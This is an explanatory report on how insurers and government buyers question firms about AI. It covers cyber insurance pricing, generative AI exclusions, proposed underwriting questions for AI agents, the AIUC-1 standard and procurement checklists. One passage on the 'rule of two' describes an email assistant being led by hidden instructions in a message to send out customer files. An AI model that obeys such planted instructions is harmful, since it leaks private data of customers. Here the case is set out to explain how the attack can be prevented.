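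The rival charges $35,000 to cover an expected loss of $50,000, so it should lose money, but it may take a while to notice. If it insures 100 such firms, it collects $3.5 million in premiums and should expect five attacks a year, costing $5 million. If the attacks are independent of each other, there will be three or fewer in about one year out of four, and the premiums will cover the claims. After a year like that, the careful insurer looks needlessly strict compared with the rival. Real attacks also tend to come in waves, so there may be several good years in a row.

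The careful insurer can respond by dropping its MFA requirement, or by keeping the customer with a sublimit on ransomware losses. Neither makes the customer harder to attack. *Insurance and enterprise*, a paper based on industry interviews, states the general problem: "Tight underwriting inhibits enterprise", including the business of insurance itself. Adriko and Nurse describe other research that calls the result a race to the bottom, in which competition for customers leaves insurers little room to improve those customers' security.

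A softer market has some advantages. During the ransomware years, some researchers worried that strict requirements would leave many businesses without any cover. A small firm that can't afford every control may be better off with a capped policy and access to the insurer's experts than with no insurance.

### Prices and demands in 2025 and 2026

S&P Global reported in 2025 that cyber insurance prices had fallen every quarter since the third quarter of 2023, based on the broker Marsh's index. The think tank FDD (2026) noted that US premiums fell 7% in one year while the number of policies hardly changed, so customers were mostly paying less for cover rather than giving it up.

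The fall in prices slowed in the United States, where they were close to flat in the first quarter of 2026, according to S&P Global. In Britain, prices were still falling by 7% on average, and by 12% for mid-sized firms. *Cyber rates keep falling* (Snape, 2026) reported in September that US prices were still declining, but that insurers were paying out a growing share of premiums in claims, a sign that prices might be near their lowest point. According to S&P Global's *Soft Market, Hard Reality*, most insurers were still making money on cyber cover despite a growing threat, although their results were starting to weaken.

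Insurers seem to have eased their demands for controls less than they have cut prices. Customers completing At-Bay's *Cyber Renewal Insurance Application* (December 2025) must still say whether they enforce MFA on all email and remote access, and whether they keep backups offline or with a cloud provider. But 8 of the 17 questions are optional, including those on endpoint tools, and customers can answer several of them with "Unknown".

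That may be a concession to customers who could easily leave. At-Bay may also need fewer answers from a firm that is renewing, because it knows more about that firm than about a new applicant and insurers can scan a customer's systems from outside. One form is not enough to settle the matter. Still, the Stimson Center's *Market Incentives* also lists MFA, backups and network protection among the usual subjects of an application. Once most customers have MFA, an insurer loses little business by asking for it.

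### What this history implies for AI

Cyber insurers sold policies for two decades with poor data on losses, so a lack of data won't stop insurers from covering AI or asking about it, though it may make their questions less useful. According to the Stimson Center, the broker Marsh used claims data and long client questionnaires to work out which precautions reduce cyber risk. State regulators also have insurers report their cyber business in a separate supplement to their annual statements. The NAIC's *2025 Cybersecurity Insurance Report* (2025) describes the supplement as giving a clearer picture since its overhaul.

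AI losses will be harder to count because they can fall under several kinds of policy. A firm might claim for a chatbot's libel under media liability, for bad automated advice under professional liability, and for an agent's mistaken payment under a third kind. Insurers may take years to see a pattern unless they label such claims as AI losses.

AI also lacks an obvious equivalent of MFA. MFA works much the same way at a dentist's office and a steel mill, a firm can buy it from a vendor, and an underwriter can ask about it in one line. The right control for AI depends more on the use. Testing for discrimination is vital for a model that screens job applicants but irrelevant for one that checks invoices. The closest equivalent may be a limit on what an AI agent can spend, delete or send without a person's approval, which is easy to describe and would matter to almost any firm with an agent.

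Insurers became strict about ransomware when heavy losses gave them the reason and the bargaining power to make demands. They have much less bargaining power in late 2026. Global commercial insurance prices fell 5% in the third quarter, the ninth straight quarterly fall, although Hemenway (2026), in *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 5% in Q3; Signs of Stabilization*, saw signs that the decline was ending. An insurer that adds difficult AI questions now risks losing customers to one that doesn't.

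A wave of cyberattacks carried out with AI could lead insurers to tighten their terms again. But they would have most reason to ask for better protection against intruders, and might still ask little about customers' own use of AI.

Even a sudden rise in losses from customers' own AI might not lead insurers to demand controls. Ransomware was one of the main reasons to buy cyber insurance, so an insurer that excluded it would have had trouble selling the policy. By contrast, AI is a small part of what a general liability policy covers, so an insurer can exclude it and keep most of its customers. Its underwriters then have little reason to ask how those customers control their AI.

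## What insurers ask about AI and what they exclude

In June 2026 At-Bay issued a new edition of the renewal form for its cyber customers. None of the form's 18 questions is about AI, and the form for new customers has no AI questions either.

A cyber insurer can learn something about AI from its older questions. At-Bay asks new customers whether at least two employees authorise and verify every transfer over $25,000. That control can stop phone fraud whether the caller is a person or an AI imitating one. A firm whose AI agent sends payments of that size on its own would have to answer "no", because an agent isn't an employee.

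Other questions can fail to reveal a firm's use of AI. At-Bay asks whether a firm posts content under licence from someone else, but a firm that fills its website with AI-generated pictures may have no licence to report. At renewal, it asks whether the firm's controls on media or intellectual property have changed. A firm that has started using an image generator without changing those controls would truthfully answer "no", although its risk has changed.

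In Philadelphia Insurance Companies' *Application-Integrated Tech E&O* (2024), technology firms estimate what percentage of their revenue comes from each kind of service. According to Law360's *Best Practices For AI Disclosures In Insurance Applications*, one line on a Philadelphia application is "artificial intelligence software/services", and the insurer does not meaningfully define AI. A payroll software company that has added a chatbot to its product could reasonably answer 0%, 100%, or whatever share of its fees it thinks the chatbot earns. This question and Philadelphia's other AI question, about using generative AI for original content, cover how much AI a firm sells or uses but not how the firm controls it.

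### Lawyers and directors

Insurers seem to ask more questions about AI of professionals, whose mistakes with it have been public. Lawyers have cited court cases that AI invented and have put clients' details into open AI systems. Speaking about AI, the owner of one law firm in Britain told the Law Gazette, "I couldn't believe the number of questions on the renewal form." The insurer asked about the firm's policies, its risk plans and how staff were using AI. This is one firm's experience, but the questions go further than Philadelphia's.

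*Questions professional indemnity insurers should be asking about their clients' AI usage*, by the law firm Browne Jacobson, includes a question about suppliers' liability for faulty AI software. Most AI suppliers heavily limit their liability. Professional indemnity policies, which cover claims by a professional's clients over faulty work, often exclude cases in which the policyholder has signed away the insurer's chance to recover money from a supplier. An accountant who answers truthfully might therefore reveal a gap in their own cover. Browne Jacobson advises insurers that don't intend this result to amend the policy with an endorsement.

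Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance covers company leaders against claims over their decisions. In January 2026 PropertyCasualty360 reported that D&O insurers were responding to AI with exclusions, higher premiums and demands for governance disclosures. The D&O Diary (2026), a trade blog, and the insurer Allianz then surveyed the blog's readers and got 250 responses. Of the insurers, 91.2% agreed that a company's lack of transparency about AI should count against it in underwriting, but only 59.1% of the brokers did. The difference is unsurprising, since brokers have to find cover for companies that may not want to disclose much. The survey measured opinions about what underwriters should do, not how many of them ask about AI.

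### Asking, excluding or selling

A policy that never mentions AI may still cover it. If a policy pays for injuries to customers and a chatbot's bad advice injures one, the insurer may have to pay. The industry calls this silent cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent as of March 2026. The lead author works for a company that arranges AI cover, which is a reason for some caution, but the paper's 37 authors also include people from insurers, universities and AI developers.

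Customers can't easily tell what AI coverage they have either. Chubb publishes a list of questions for companies' risk managers, including which of their policies an AI loss would most likely fall under, with seven possibilities ranging from crime to general liability. Chubb's companion list for brokers includes whether the customer's cyber policy would respond if an attacker tricked a chatbot with hidden instructions.

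An insurer that wants to end silent cover can ask customers about AI and price the risk, exclude it, or sell specific cover for it. Suppose a general liability insurer has 10,000 small customers, each paying $3,000 a year, and suspects that AI adds between $20 and $200 a year to each customer's expected claims.

If reviewing each customer's answers about AI takes $100 of staff time, asking costs $1 million a year. The expected cost of AI claims is between $200,000 and $2 million, so the insurer could spend more on the questions than on the claims. An exclusion needs one new form. If 1% of customers leave over it, the insurer loses $300,000 in premiums but also stops paying those customers' claims.

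Asking customers about their AI is worthwhile for an insurer that sells specific AI cover. If 500 customers each pay $2,000 for this cover and reviewing their answers costs $50,000, the insurer spends 5% of its $1 million in premiums on the review. Whether the rest covers the claims depends on how well the customers control their AI.

An insurer can treat AI differently across products. Philadelphia, for example, asks technology firms about AI and has also filed an AI exclusion form with regulators. According to Trout and colleagues, Munich Re's head of AI insurance expects companies to try to buy back the cover that exclusions remove.

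### The exclusions that took effect in 2026

Verisk, whose standard policy wording many US insurers use, made three generative AI exclusions for general liability available from 1 January 2026. Insurers choose whether to add them. The wording defines generative AI as a machine-based learning system "trained on data with the ability to create content or responses", including text, images, audio, video and code. It removes cover for losses "arising out of" such a system.

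Trout and colleagues consider the definition workable for an exclusion but note that it does not distinguish a chatbot that answers a question from an agent that acts for weeks. The definition would probably not include an agent that follows fixed rules, because such an agent is not trained on data.

Insurers including Berkley, AIG, Great American, Cincinnati Financial and Frederick Mutual filed broader exclusions. Berkley filed one for D&O, professional and fiduciary liability, and another that extends to general liability. From the January 2026 renewals, some insurers of architects and engineers excluded AI-generated drawings, specifications and code. US regulators had approved over 80% of AI exclusion forms by the time Trout and colleagues wrote.

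Suppose a furniture shop's chatbot tells a customer to hang a shelf with the wrong screws, and the shelf falls on a child. Under Verisk's wording the shop would probably have no cover, because the claim arises out of the chatbot's answer. Now suppose the shop uses no AI, but the shelf's manufacturer used AI to calculate the bracket's strength. Berkley's absolute exclusion applies to anyone's use of AI, so the insurer could refuse the shop's claim because of the manufacturer's use, which no answer on the shop's application form would have revealed.

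Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’* warns policyholders that insurers are narrowing AI cover separately in cyber, technology, D&O and employment policies, which can leave a loss that no policy covers.

### Why an exclusion ends the questions

An underwriter asks about a control because the answer changes what the insurer expects to pay. Once the policy excludes AI losses, the expected payment for them is close to zero however often the customer tests its AI. The insurer then has no reason to ask about AI controls, offer a discount for good ones or require fixes before cover starts. It may still ask about AI after a loss to find out whether the exclusion applies, but that is too late to prevent the loss.

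An insurer that excludes AI losses also won't record the AI claims it doesn't pay, so in five years it may know no more about which controls work than it does now. Trout and colleagues call an exclusion a market exit "with no clear path to re-entry".

Exclusions can still make some firms more careful, because a firm has more reason to prevent its chatbot's mistakes if it must pay for them itself. This works best for a large company that reads its policy and can afford the loss. A small firm may not notice the exclusion until it makes a claim, and if it can't pay, the person it harmed bears the cost. Exclusions may also lead firms to buy specific AI cover, and the underwriter will then ask about AI. How often that happens depends on whether insurers offer such cover for the risks firms face.

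### Fifty-five threats and 26 products

Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, tried to map what insurers cover. They listed 55 AI threats, mostly from security catalogues, and 26 insurance items: 14 AI products or endorsements, 6 ordinary kinds of policy and 6 exclusions or expected exclusions. For each of the 1,430 combinations, three people independently classified the public material as showing express cover, silence, exclusion or no position. They used language models to find sources and check consistency, but people made the final decisions and chose the more conservative classification when they couldn't settle a disagreement.

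| Code | Combinations | Share of all | Share of those with a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressly covered | 243 | 17.0% | 52.7% |
| Silent or unclear | 127 | 8.9% | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 6.4% | 19.7% |
| No position or too little evidence | 969 | 67.8% | – |

The 52.7% figure overstates how much AI cover the market offers. If a product page named a threat, such as an AI inventing facts, the researchers counted it as covered, even though the contract might be narrower. They describe their figures for cover as an upper bound. The sample also raises the figure, because more than half of the 26 are products or endorsements that insurers designed to cover AI. A start-up's policy has the same weight as a Verisk form that any US insurer using Verisk's wording could adopt.

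The researchers counted exclusions more cautiously. They marked only three threats as excluded by Verisk's wording, but acknowledged that a broad reading of "arising out of" would exclude many more. Berkley's exclusion for D&O and professional policies accounts for 39 threats by itself.

Nine insurance products expressly cover claims that AI infringed someone's intellectual property, and eight cover facts invented by AI. None expressly covers "shadow AI", which is staff using AI tools their employer hasn't approved. To cover it, an insurer would have to ask for something like the AI inventory that bank examiners and insurance regulators request.

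Cover also doesn't match reported harm. In a companion study, the researchers matched the 55 threats to 3,054 public AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products covered model drift, in which a model gets worse as the world changes, although the researchers found no incidents of it. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most common recent threat. In 2024, criminals used a deepfake of a finance chief on a video call to steal $25 million from the engineering firm Arup. The comparison is a little unfair to insurers, because a gradual decline in a model's sales forecasts won't make the news. Public incident reports also don't include what insurers paid, and the newer AI insurers have less than two years of experience and publish no loss data.

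### What specific cover looks like

Some sellers add AI cover to policies that technology firms already buy. Embroker (2025) announced that it would include an AI endorsement in every quote for technology and cyber cover, and Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the insurer Corgi was adding AI cover to technology policies. If Embroker does this, it probably isn't choosing customers by how they control their AI, unless it asks about that elsewhere on the application form.

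Some insurers sell separate AI liability policies, with limits of up to $50 million. Trout and colleagues describe these policies as expensive, scarce and often narrow, and think the largest companies will need limits ten to a hundred times higher.

Since 2018, Munich Re has sold a different arrangement, in which it backs the performance guarantee that an AI vendor gives its customers. A vendor might promise, for example, that its system will read 98% of invoices correctly. Munich Re needs to know how accurate the system is, and the vendor has to keep reporting results during the contract. These results are more useful evidence than a yes or no on an annual form, but the arrangement only suits tasks in which people can agree on what counts as an error.

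### The questions proposed for AI agents

Trout and colleagues propose that underwriters of AI agents first ask whether the agent deals with customers, whether it recommends actions or carries them out, how much people oversee it, whether it works with other agents, and how open-ended its task is.

To show why these matter, they compare an agent that trades on its own for a brokerage with one that summarises internal documents for a law firm. Both could use the same model with the same safeguards, but the trading agent can lose money before anyone notices, whereas a lawyer can check a summary against the original. The risk also depends on how broad the task is. An agent told to buy 500 shares if the price falls below $20 has few ways to go wrong, while one told to manage a portfolio could take risks that nobody thought to forbid.

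The researchers expect some of the most useful answers to be about people. An underwriter would ask who manages the firm's AI risk, what powers and track record that person has, and whether they can explain the safeguards on the firm's agents. Buying a good AI policy document is easier than coaching a manager to explain one in conversation.

One suggested test of the manager's knowledge is the "rule of two", under which an agent should have at most two of three abilities: handling input from untrusted sources, reading private data, and communicating with outsiders or making important changes. An email assistant with all three could receive a message with hidden instructions and follow them by sending out customer files. If a person has to approve every outgoing email, the attack fails.

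Insurers could ask about the rule of two in one line of a form, as they can with multi-factor authentication. Leung and colleagues found no insurance product that expressly covered or excluded the combination of private data, untrusted content and outside communication. They recommend that underwriters consider this combination when choosing customers, before anyone tries to price it separately.

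Underwriters would also ask for incident logs, plans for responding to failures, and the rate at which staff override the agent. A rate of zero may mean that the agent is excellent or that staff have stopped checking its work.

All of this is a proposal, and nobody has shown that the answers predict claims. Trout and colleagues want trade bodies to turn such questions into model forms. But they consider forms inadequate by themselves, because customers often answer wrongly and annual answers soon go out of date. They would add tests of how the agent does its normal work and "red teaming", in which testers try to make it misbehave.

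### AIUC-1, a standard with insurance attached

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) maintains a standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, and arranges liability insurance of up to $50 million tied to an audit against that standard. Trout and colleagues compare AIUC-1 with three other standards and frameworks.

| Standard or framework | Can a firm get a certificate? | Must the AI reach a set test score? | What it requires on invented answers |
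|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 42001 | Yes | No | No specific control |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | No | No | Nothing, but it recommends safeguards |
| STAR for AI | Yes | No | A general check for invalid outputs |
| AIUC-1 | Yes | Yes | Specific safeguards and an outside test |

For an agent that answers customers' questions, AIUC-1 prescribes safeguards such as visible citations and filters that check answers against source material. The agent must then pass quarterly third-party tests of security, safety and reliability. AIUC also revises the standard every quarter, while ISO and NIST take years to revise theirs. The frequent revisions keep the standard current but make it more burdensome, because a firm that complied in March may have more work to do in June.

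AIUC has an interest in both the standard and the insurance, which gives it a reason to keep the tests strict. If they are too easy, AIUC will arrange cover for bad AI agents and the claims will damage its business, whereas an auditor that sells no insurance loses little when a certified system fails. But AIUC is a managing general agent, a company that writes policies on behalf of insurers, which bear much of the loss. AIUC also gains customers when more firms want its certificate, so it could be tempted to make the tests easy enough to pass or to promote its standard over better ones. If the certified firm pays for its own tests, as companies usually pay their auditors, the tester also has a reason to be lenient.

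The table's comparison has the same problem. Trout and some of the other authors work for AIUC, and AIUC-1 is the only one of the four standards that requires a test score. They disclose the conflict, say they applied the same criteria to each one's published text, and list AIUC-1's disadvantages. The co-authors from elsewhere take no position on AIUC-1's merits. The facts in the table are easy to check against the standards, but the choice of what to compare favours AIUC-1. A table that included cost or years of use would make ISO and NIST look better.

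Insurers have combined standards and cover before. In 1894 property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical equipment, because electricity was causing fires. Its mark became a common condition for insurance, and lawmakers later relied on its standards in electrical codes. The laboratory no longer depends on insurers' money. AIUC could earn similar trust by letting rival insurers compare insurance claims involving certified and uncertified AI agents.

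### Is AI too new or too correlated to insure?

Many insurers would say that the problem with AI is the risk itself, and that better questions wouldn't help. They would argue in part that AI is too new. Insurers set prices from past claims, but claims from two years ago involve systems that few customers still use. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that the length of task an agent can complete doubles about every four months.

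AI losses may also all happen at once. Three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) supply over 80% of the large models that businesses build on. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers might absorb a very large loss at one customer, but could not readily price a supplier's mistake that affected many customers.

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, and each has a 1% chance each year of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects ten a year, costing $10 million, and more than twenty will occur in less than one year in 500. If all the customers use the same model and it fails for everyone at once, the average is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. It needs far more capital to survive that year, and customers would have to pay for it.

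Trout and colleagues reply that insurers have priced new dangers before. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers had few accidents to study, so they relied on engineers and inspections. They put serious accidents at about one in 400 reactor-years, which proved to be the right order of magnitude, while a government report estimated one in 20,000. AI insurers could use test results in the same way. This is a good answer to the claim that insurers need past losses. It is less convincing for ordinary customers, since an insurer can send engineers to a few dozen reactors but not to 100,000 small firms with chatbots.

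To limit correlated losses, they suggest excluding only losses caused by a failure at the model supplier and covering the customer's own mistakes, such as giving an agent too much access. The insurer then still has a reason to ask about what the customer controls. This approach depends on good records. If a chatbot invents a refund policy, the cause might be the supplier's model or the customer's badly written instructions, and without logs the insurer and customer will argue over which it was after the claim.

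Under a narrow exclusion like this, somebody still bears the loss when a supplier fails. Leung and colleagues found no product that covers a supplier failure that affects many insured firms. They considered ways to share the loss, including industry pools, catastrophe bonds, and a government guarantee. They expect insurers to start with simpler measures, such as low caps on these losses or exclusions that name them.

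## Buying AI by checklist

An insurer that distrusts a customer's AI can exclude it from the policy and stop asking about it, but a buyer can't. If a city buys a chatbot that gives residents wrong information about building permits, the city has to deal with the residents, so it has good reason to question the vendor before paying.

### From screening to exit

Suppose a city is buying that permit chatbot from a small software company, which built it on a large AI developer's model. The city first screens the purchase to decide how much scrutiny it needs. US federal agencies, for example, judge whether an AI system is likely to be "high-impact", meaning its output will be the main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety, or access to things like housing and credit. A chatbot that explains permit rules probably isn't high-impact, but one that rejects applications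 might be.

The city then sends the vendor a questionnaire and asks for supporting evidence, such as an auditor's certificate or a test report, though a test the city runs itself is better. One real vendor has told local governments that its system has "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". The city could check a claim like that with its own questions. If the chatbot got 16 out of 20 right, the city would learn little, because a 90% accurate system does that badly or worse about 13% of the time. If it got 160 out of 200 right, the city could safely reject the claim, because a 90% accurate system would do that badly less than once in 10,000 tests.

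If the city is satisfied, the two sides sign a contract. The city then monitors the chatbot until it renews the contract or leaves.

The signed contract is the enforceable step in the purchase. The city will struggle to hold the vendor to its answers, even those that may have won it the sale, unless the contract repeats them as promises. Monitoring and exit also depend on the contract, because without the right terms the vendor may refuse to let the city test the system or to return the city's data in a usable format.

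| Vendor's answer | Contract term that would give it force |
|---|---|
| "The chatbot is 90% accurate" | It must score 90% on the city's own questions every quarter, or the city can withhold payment |
| "We don't train on customers' data" | A permanent ban on training with the city's data |
| "We update the model regularly" | Notice of each update, and 30 days to test the new version before it replaces the old one |
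| "You can leave whenever you like" | Return of all data in a named format within 30 days |

The city needs to get these promises before it signs, while the vendor still wants the sale. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*. Cities had to sign contracts before they could use AI systems that vendors kept behind paywalls, and several employees regretted the terms after the AI caused harm. One city was struggling to reach its vendor when it discovered that its contract included only five support calls.

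### What public buyers ask for

The US government buys enough AI to set many of its own terms. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), known as M-25-22, told federal agencies how to buy AI. Vought directs the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB).

Agencies must, as far as practicable, test competing products before choosing one. Their contracts must let them keep testing afterwards. The contracts must also permanently bar vendors from training commercial AI on non-public government data without the agency's consent. When an agency runs its own evaluation, it must choose the test data, and the vendor shouldn't have access to them because it could then prepare for the test.

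Other parts are weaker. OMB only encourages agencies to require vendors to roll back updates that perform worse, and asks them to consider requiring notice of new AI features. M-25-22 has applied to new solicitations since 30 September 2025, but it does not apply to intelligence agencies, national security systems, or common commercial products in which AI is a minor part, such as word processors that suggest the next few words.

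In December 2025 OMB issued a second memorandum, M-26-04, to carry out an executive order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The order requires the large language models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, tells agencies to request at least four things from a vendor:

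- the policy on acceptable uses of the model
- a summary, or "card", describing the model, the system or its data
- guides for users
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles

The model's developer has usually already written the first two, and a general email inbox may satisfy the last, so a vendor could probably assemble all four in an afternoon. Agencies may ask for more, such as bias test results and the standing instructions given to the model.

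Vought also tells agencies to treat relevant requirements as material to payment, so that an agency can end the contract if the vendor refuses to fix a violation. Hickok (2026) criticised OMB for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The second criticism seems especially fair because agencies need to change existing contracts only where practicable and can wait until they are about to extend one.

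Both memoranda bind agencies, but a vendor has to comply only with what an agency writes into the contract, so the wording of standard clauses matters a great deal. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges many purchases for the rest of the government, published drafts of a clause for language models in March and June 2026. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), GSA then issued the clause as a class deviation, a departure from its purchasing regulations that it can use before formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on 19 October and will remain GSA's policy until the agency withdraws it or turns it into a rule.

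The vendor has seven days to report a material change that makes the model's outputs noticeably more biased, less truthful or less well guarded. It has 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The government can test the model and suspend its use at any time.

The government made a concession to vendors on the cost of ending a contract. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor failed to perform, the vendor owes decommissioning costs only up to 25% of the value of the affected order. On a $400,000 order, the cap is $100,000, so if shutting the system down and moving the data cost $160,000, the agency would have to pay the other $60,000.

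Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommends that private companies use GSA's structure at their next renewal, because it combines notice of a model change with access to the new model and the right to test it. A company that hears only that its current model will disappear in 60 days still doesn't know whether the replacement works. Zava acknowledges that a private buyer may lack GSA's bargaining power.

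Local governments have even less bargaining power, so some of them pooled it. Vendors were reluctant to answer the City of San José's questions about privacy and data use, and other governments had the same trouble, according to the city's *Government AI Coalition*. San José started the GovAI Coalition in November 2023 with about 50 agencies, and by August 2025 it had over 850.

The coalition's AI FactSheet has 23 open-ended questions for vendors. No law requires its use, but a city can make it a condition of bidding, and a vendor has to complete one to join the coalition. The coalition also publishes contract terms that cities can adopt, including some that require vendors to fix AI incidents and let the city audit performance. Carnegie Endowment (2024) considered the FactSheet and the contract terms critical to reforming how governments buy AI, in an article co-written by someone who works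 on AI for San José.

| Instrument | Who has to follow it | Where it stands in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| M-25-22 | Most federal agencies | In force |
| M-26-04 | Federal agencies that buy language models | In force until December 2027, unless OMB decides otherwise |
| GSA clause | Vendors whose contracts include it | In force since October 2026, with formal rulemaking to follow |
| AI FactSheet | Vendors, if a buyer insists | Voluntary |

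### Useful answers and typical answers

Sacramento County's *AI FactSheet*, a copy of the coalition's form, includes the question "What is your current level of performance on these metrics?" A useful answer from the permit chatbot's vendor might be that the March version answered 460 of 500 questions correctly, declined to answer 25, and got 15 wrong, mostly about fees. The vendor would also name the three cities whose residents supplied the questions. The city would then know to check the chatbot's fee answers and to compare its own rules with those of the three cities.

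ICMA's *AI FactSheet* (2025), the version from an association of city managers, includes a question for vendors: "Was all training data legally obtained and its use fully licensed?" A bare "yes" is nearly useless. A useful answer would separate the data the vendor added, such as permit manuals from particular cities, from the data the developer used to train the underlying model, and would state what the vendor doesn't know.

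Vendors rarely give answers like these. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, scored 39 completed FactSheets on a three-point scale and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from the public sector. Vendors did best at explaining what their systems were for, with 16 of the 39 FactSheets getting full marks on this. Twenty-two got the lowest mark on training data, for answers such as "tens of thousands of images", and 22 got the lowest mark on evaluation.

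In 21 of the FactSheets, vendors reported no performance results. In 18 of those, they mentioned a measure, such as accuracy, but gave no number. Some vendors answered the question with marketing claims. One reported a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time", which may interest a buyer but doesn't show whether the reports were correct.

Vendors had commercial reasons to disclose little. The coalition publishes completed FactSheets in a searchable registry, so a form may be the first thing a customer sees about a product, and one vendor wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on it. Vendors also feared that competitors would read their answers in the registry or through a public records request. The researchers judged only what vendors would put in writing for the public, and some vendors probably tell buyers more in private meetings. But many governments first asked for the form to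 get evidence, and most completed forms provide little.

### Where the answers run out

A bank that expects examiners to ask about its AI vendors has to question those vendors first. If it uses a tool that summarises loan files, it might ask the tool's vendor whether anyone trains AI on the files. The vendor can answer for its own systems, but if it sends the files to an AI developer's model, it also has to ask the developer, and may get only a link to the developer's standard terms. The vendor can pass that link to the bank, which can show it to the examiner.

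The developer may publish one document for everybody because answering each customer would take too much work, not because it is hiding something. If 20,000 business customers each sent a questionnaire that took ten hours to complete, answering them all would take 200,000 hours, or about 100 people working full-time for a year. The developer also has little reason to negotiate special terms with a software company that pays it $50,000 a year, because losing that customer would hardly affect its revenue.

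Vendors told Kuehnert and colleagues that they often couldn't disclose what buyers wanted, because they had built on somebody else's model and didn't have the information. Some suggested that the FactSheet offer standard answers for common models, since "everyone is using GPT". This is sensible, because each vendor would then have to describe only what it had added, but it wouldn't help with questions the model's developer would rather not answer.

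Even the federal government has this problem. Vought concedes in M-26-04 that when an agency buys through a reseller, the information it gets depends on whether the developer is willing to cooperate. In the June draft of its clause, GSA tried to extend duties through the whole supply chain. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) noted in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that these duties reached companies that might not be party to the main contract.

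The contractors' association PSC (2026) called the duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Such a developer may not know that a contractor is using its model. Bruce Andrews of the chipmaker Nvidia argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship."

GSA largely accepted this argument. In the final clause, the duties pass only to subcontractors that handle government data. This protects the data, because a developer that never receives them can't leak them. But a developer that doesn't handle the data has no duty to explain how it trained or tested the model, even though the agency may also depend on that training and testing.

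A buyer can work around some of these gaps by testing. The bank can compare 300 summaries with the original loan files without knowing anything about the training data. But no test will show whether the developer had a licence for its training data or has deleted a customer's file. On those points, the bank needs a promise from a company that would have to pay if the promise were false. Some cities negotiate over this directly, asking whether the vendor will cover their costs if someone sues them for bias.

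### Purchases that skip the checklist

Johnson and colleagues found that cities usually acquired AI without formal bidding. In many cities, employees could buy anything below a set price with a government payment card. Cities also used free tools, accepted donated ones, or "piggybacked" on a contract another government had negotiated. In each case the city could accept the vendor's terms without asking its own questions.

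An AI project can be risky even when it costs little. *AI Procurement Checklists* (Zick, Kortz and colleagues, 2024) describes a city that used cameras and AI to study parking in a neighbourhood with a history of excessive policing. The study covered one square, so it cost too little to trigger the full purchasing process. In another case, officials bought software to help welfare caseworkers evaluate claims. Nobody had planned for AI when the purchase began, but the software used it to decide the order in which caseworkers saw the claims. Governments also build some AI themselves, so purchasing rules don't apply to it. A lawyer for the Brazilian government considered this a significant obstacle there, because public bodies develop most of their AI in-house.

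Three of the seven cities in the study by Johnson and colleagues set up an AI review outside the formal purchasing process so that they could also check free and cheap tools. One of them built the review into the online system that employees already used for purchases. These reviews catch more tools, but employees can still use a free website without telling anyone. One employee did this with a transcription website, and officials worried that its operator might collect residents' information.

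When a vendor does complete a questionnaire, someone has to judge the answers. A privacy specialist in one city asked vendors for performance figures but didn't know which figures were good enough. Zick and colleagues studied two checklists, one from the Canadian government and one from the World Economic Forum, and spoke to officials in Canada, Brazil and Singapore. They compare a checklist to a pilot's preflight checklist, which reminds an expert what to check but can't teach a passenger to fly. They warn that a government without experts may accept an answer because it is plausible.

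Bias testing shows how this can happen. Canada requires tests for unintended bias in the data. Suppose a vendor shows that its model for predicting whether defendants will reoffend is 90% accurate for both black and white defendants. Out of 1,000 people in each group, the model might still wrongly label 80 black defendants as high risk and 20 as low risk, but 20 white defendants as high risk and 80 as low risk. Four times as many black defendants would then be wrongly at risk of harsher treatment. An official who doesn't know to ask which kinds of error the model makes could approve it.

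Some vendors refused to answer. In one city, a vendor told an IT director that basic information about its model's performance was proprietary. City policy required an AI review before purchase and treated that answer as unacceptable, so the director refused to buy. In other cities, reviewers had no power to stop purchases, and many went ahead even though the vendor hadn't met the city's standards. Giving reviewers that power may do more than adding questions to the checklist.

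These interviews ended in June 2024. They covered seven cities, most of them large, and included no vendors. Cities may have improved since, but Kuehnert and colleagues found thin answers in FactSheets that vendors had submitted by October 2025, so better questions had not fixed the problem by then.

### Long forms and short ones

The best argument for a long standard form is that buyers don't always know what to ask. One city bought a chatbot without considering that it might invent facts. Vendors can also answer a standard form once for many customers, and buyers can in principle compare the answers.

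But the open questions on a long form let the vendor choose what to disclose. A short list of specific questions can be much harder to evade. The city could ask the vendor how many of these 200 questions its chatbot answers correctly, what the chatbot does when it doesn't know, and whether the city can keep the old version while testing the new one. Someone without technical training can judge the replies.

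Kuehnert and colleagues suggest studying whether specific legal requirements produce better disclosure than open questions. Their example is New York City's law on bias audits of hiring tools, which uses measures such as the impact ratio. If a tool selects 30% of the applicants from one group and 50% from the group with the highest selection rate, the first group's impact ratio is 0.6. A buyer can easily see whether a vendor has supplied that number, but it doesn't reveal problems nobody thought to measure. The researchers don't claim that such rules work better.

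A sensible buyer would probably use both, reading the long form to find the risks, then asking a few specific questions about them and putting the answers in the contract. Kuehnert and colleagues likewise recommend using the FactSheet to start a conversation. If a vendor writes that it controls bias through "a mandatory human review process", the city can ask who the reviewers are and how often they overrule the system.

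### Buyers with other aims

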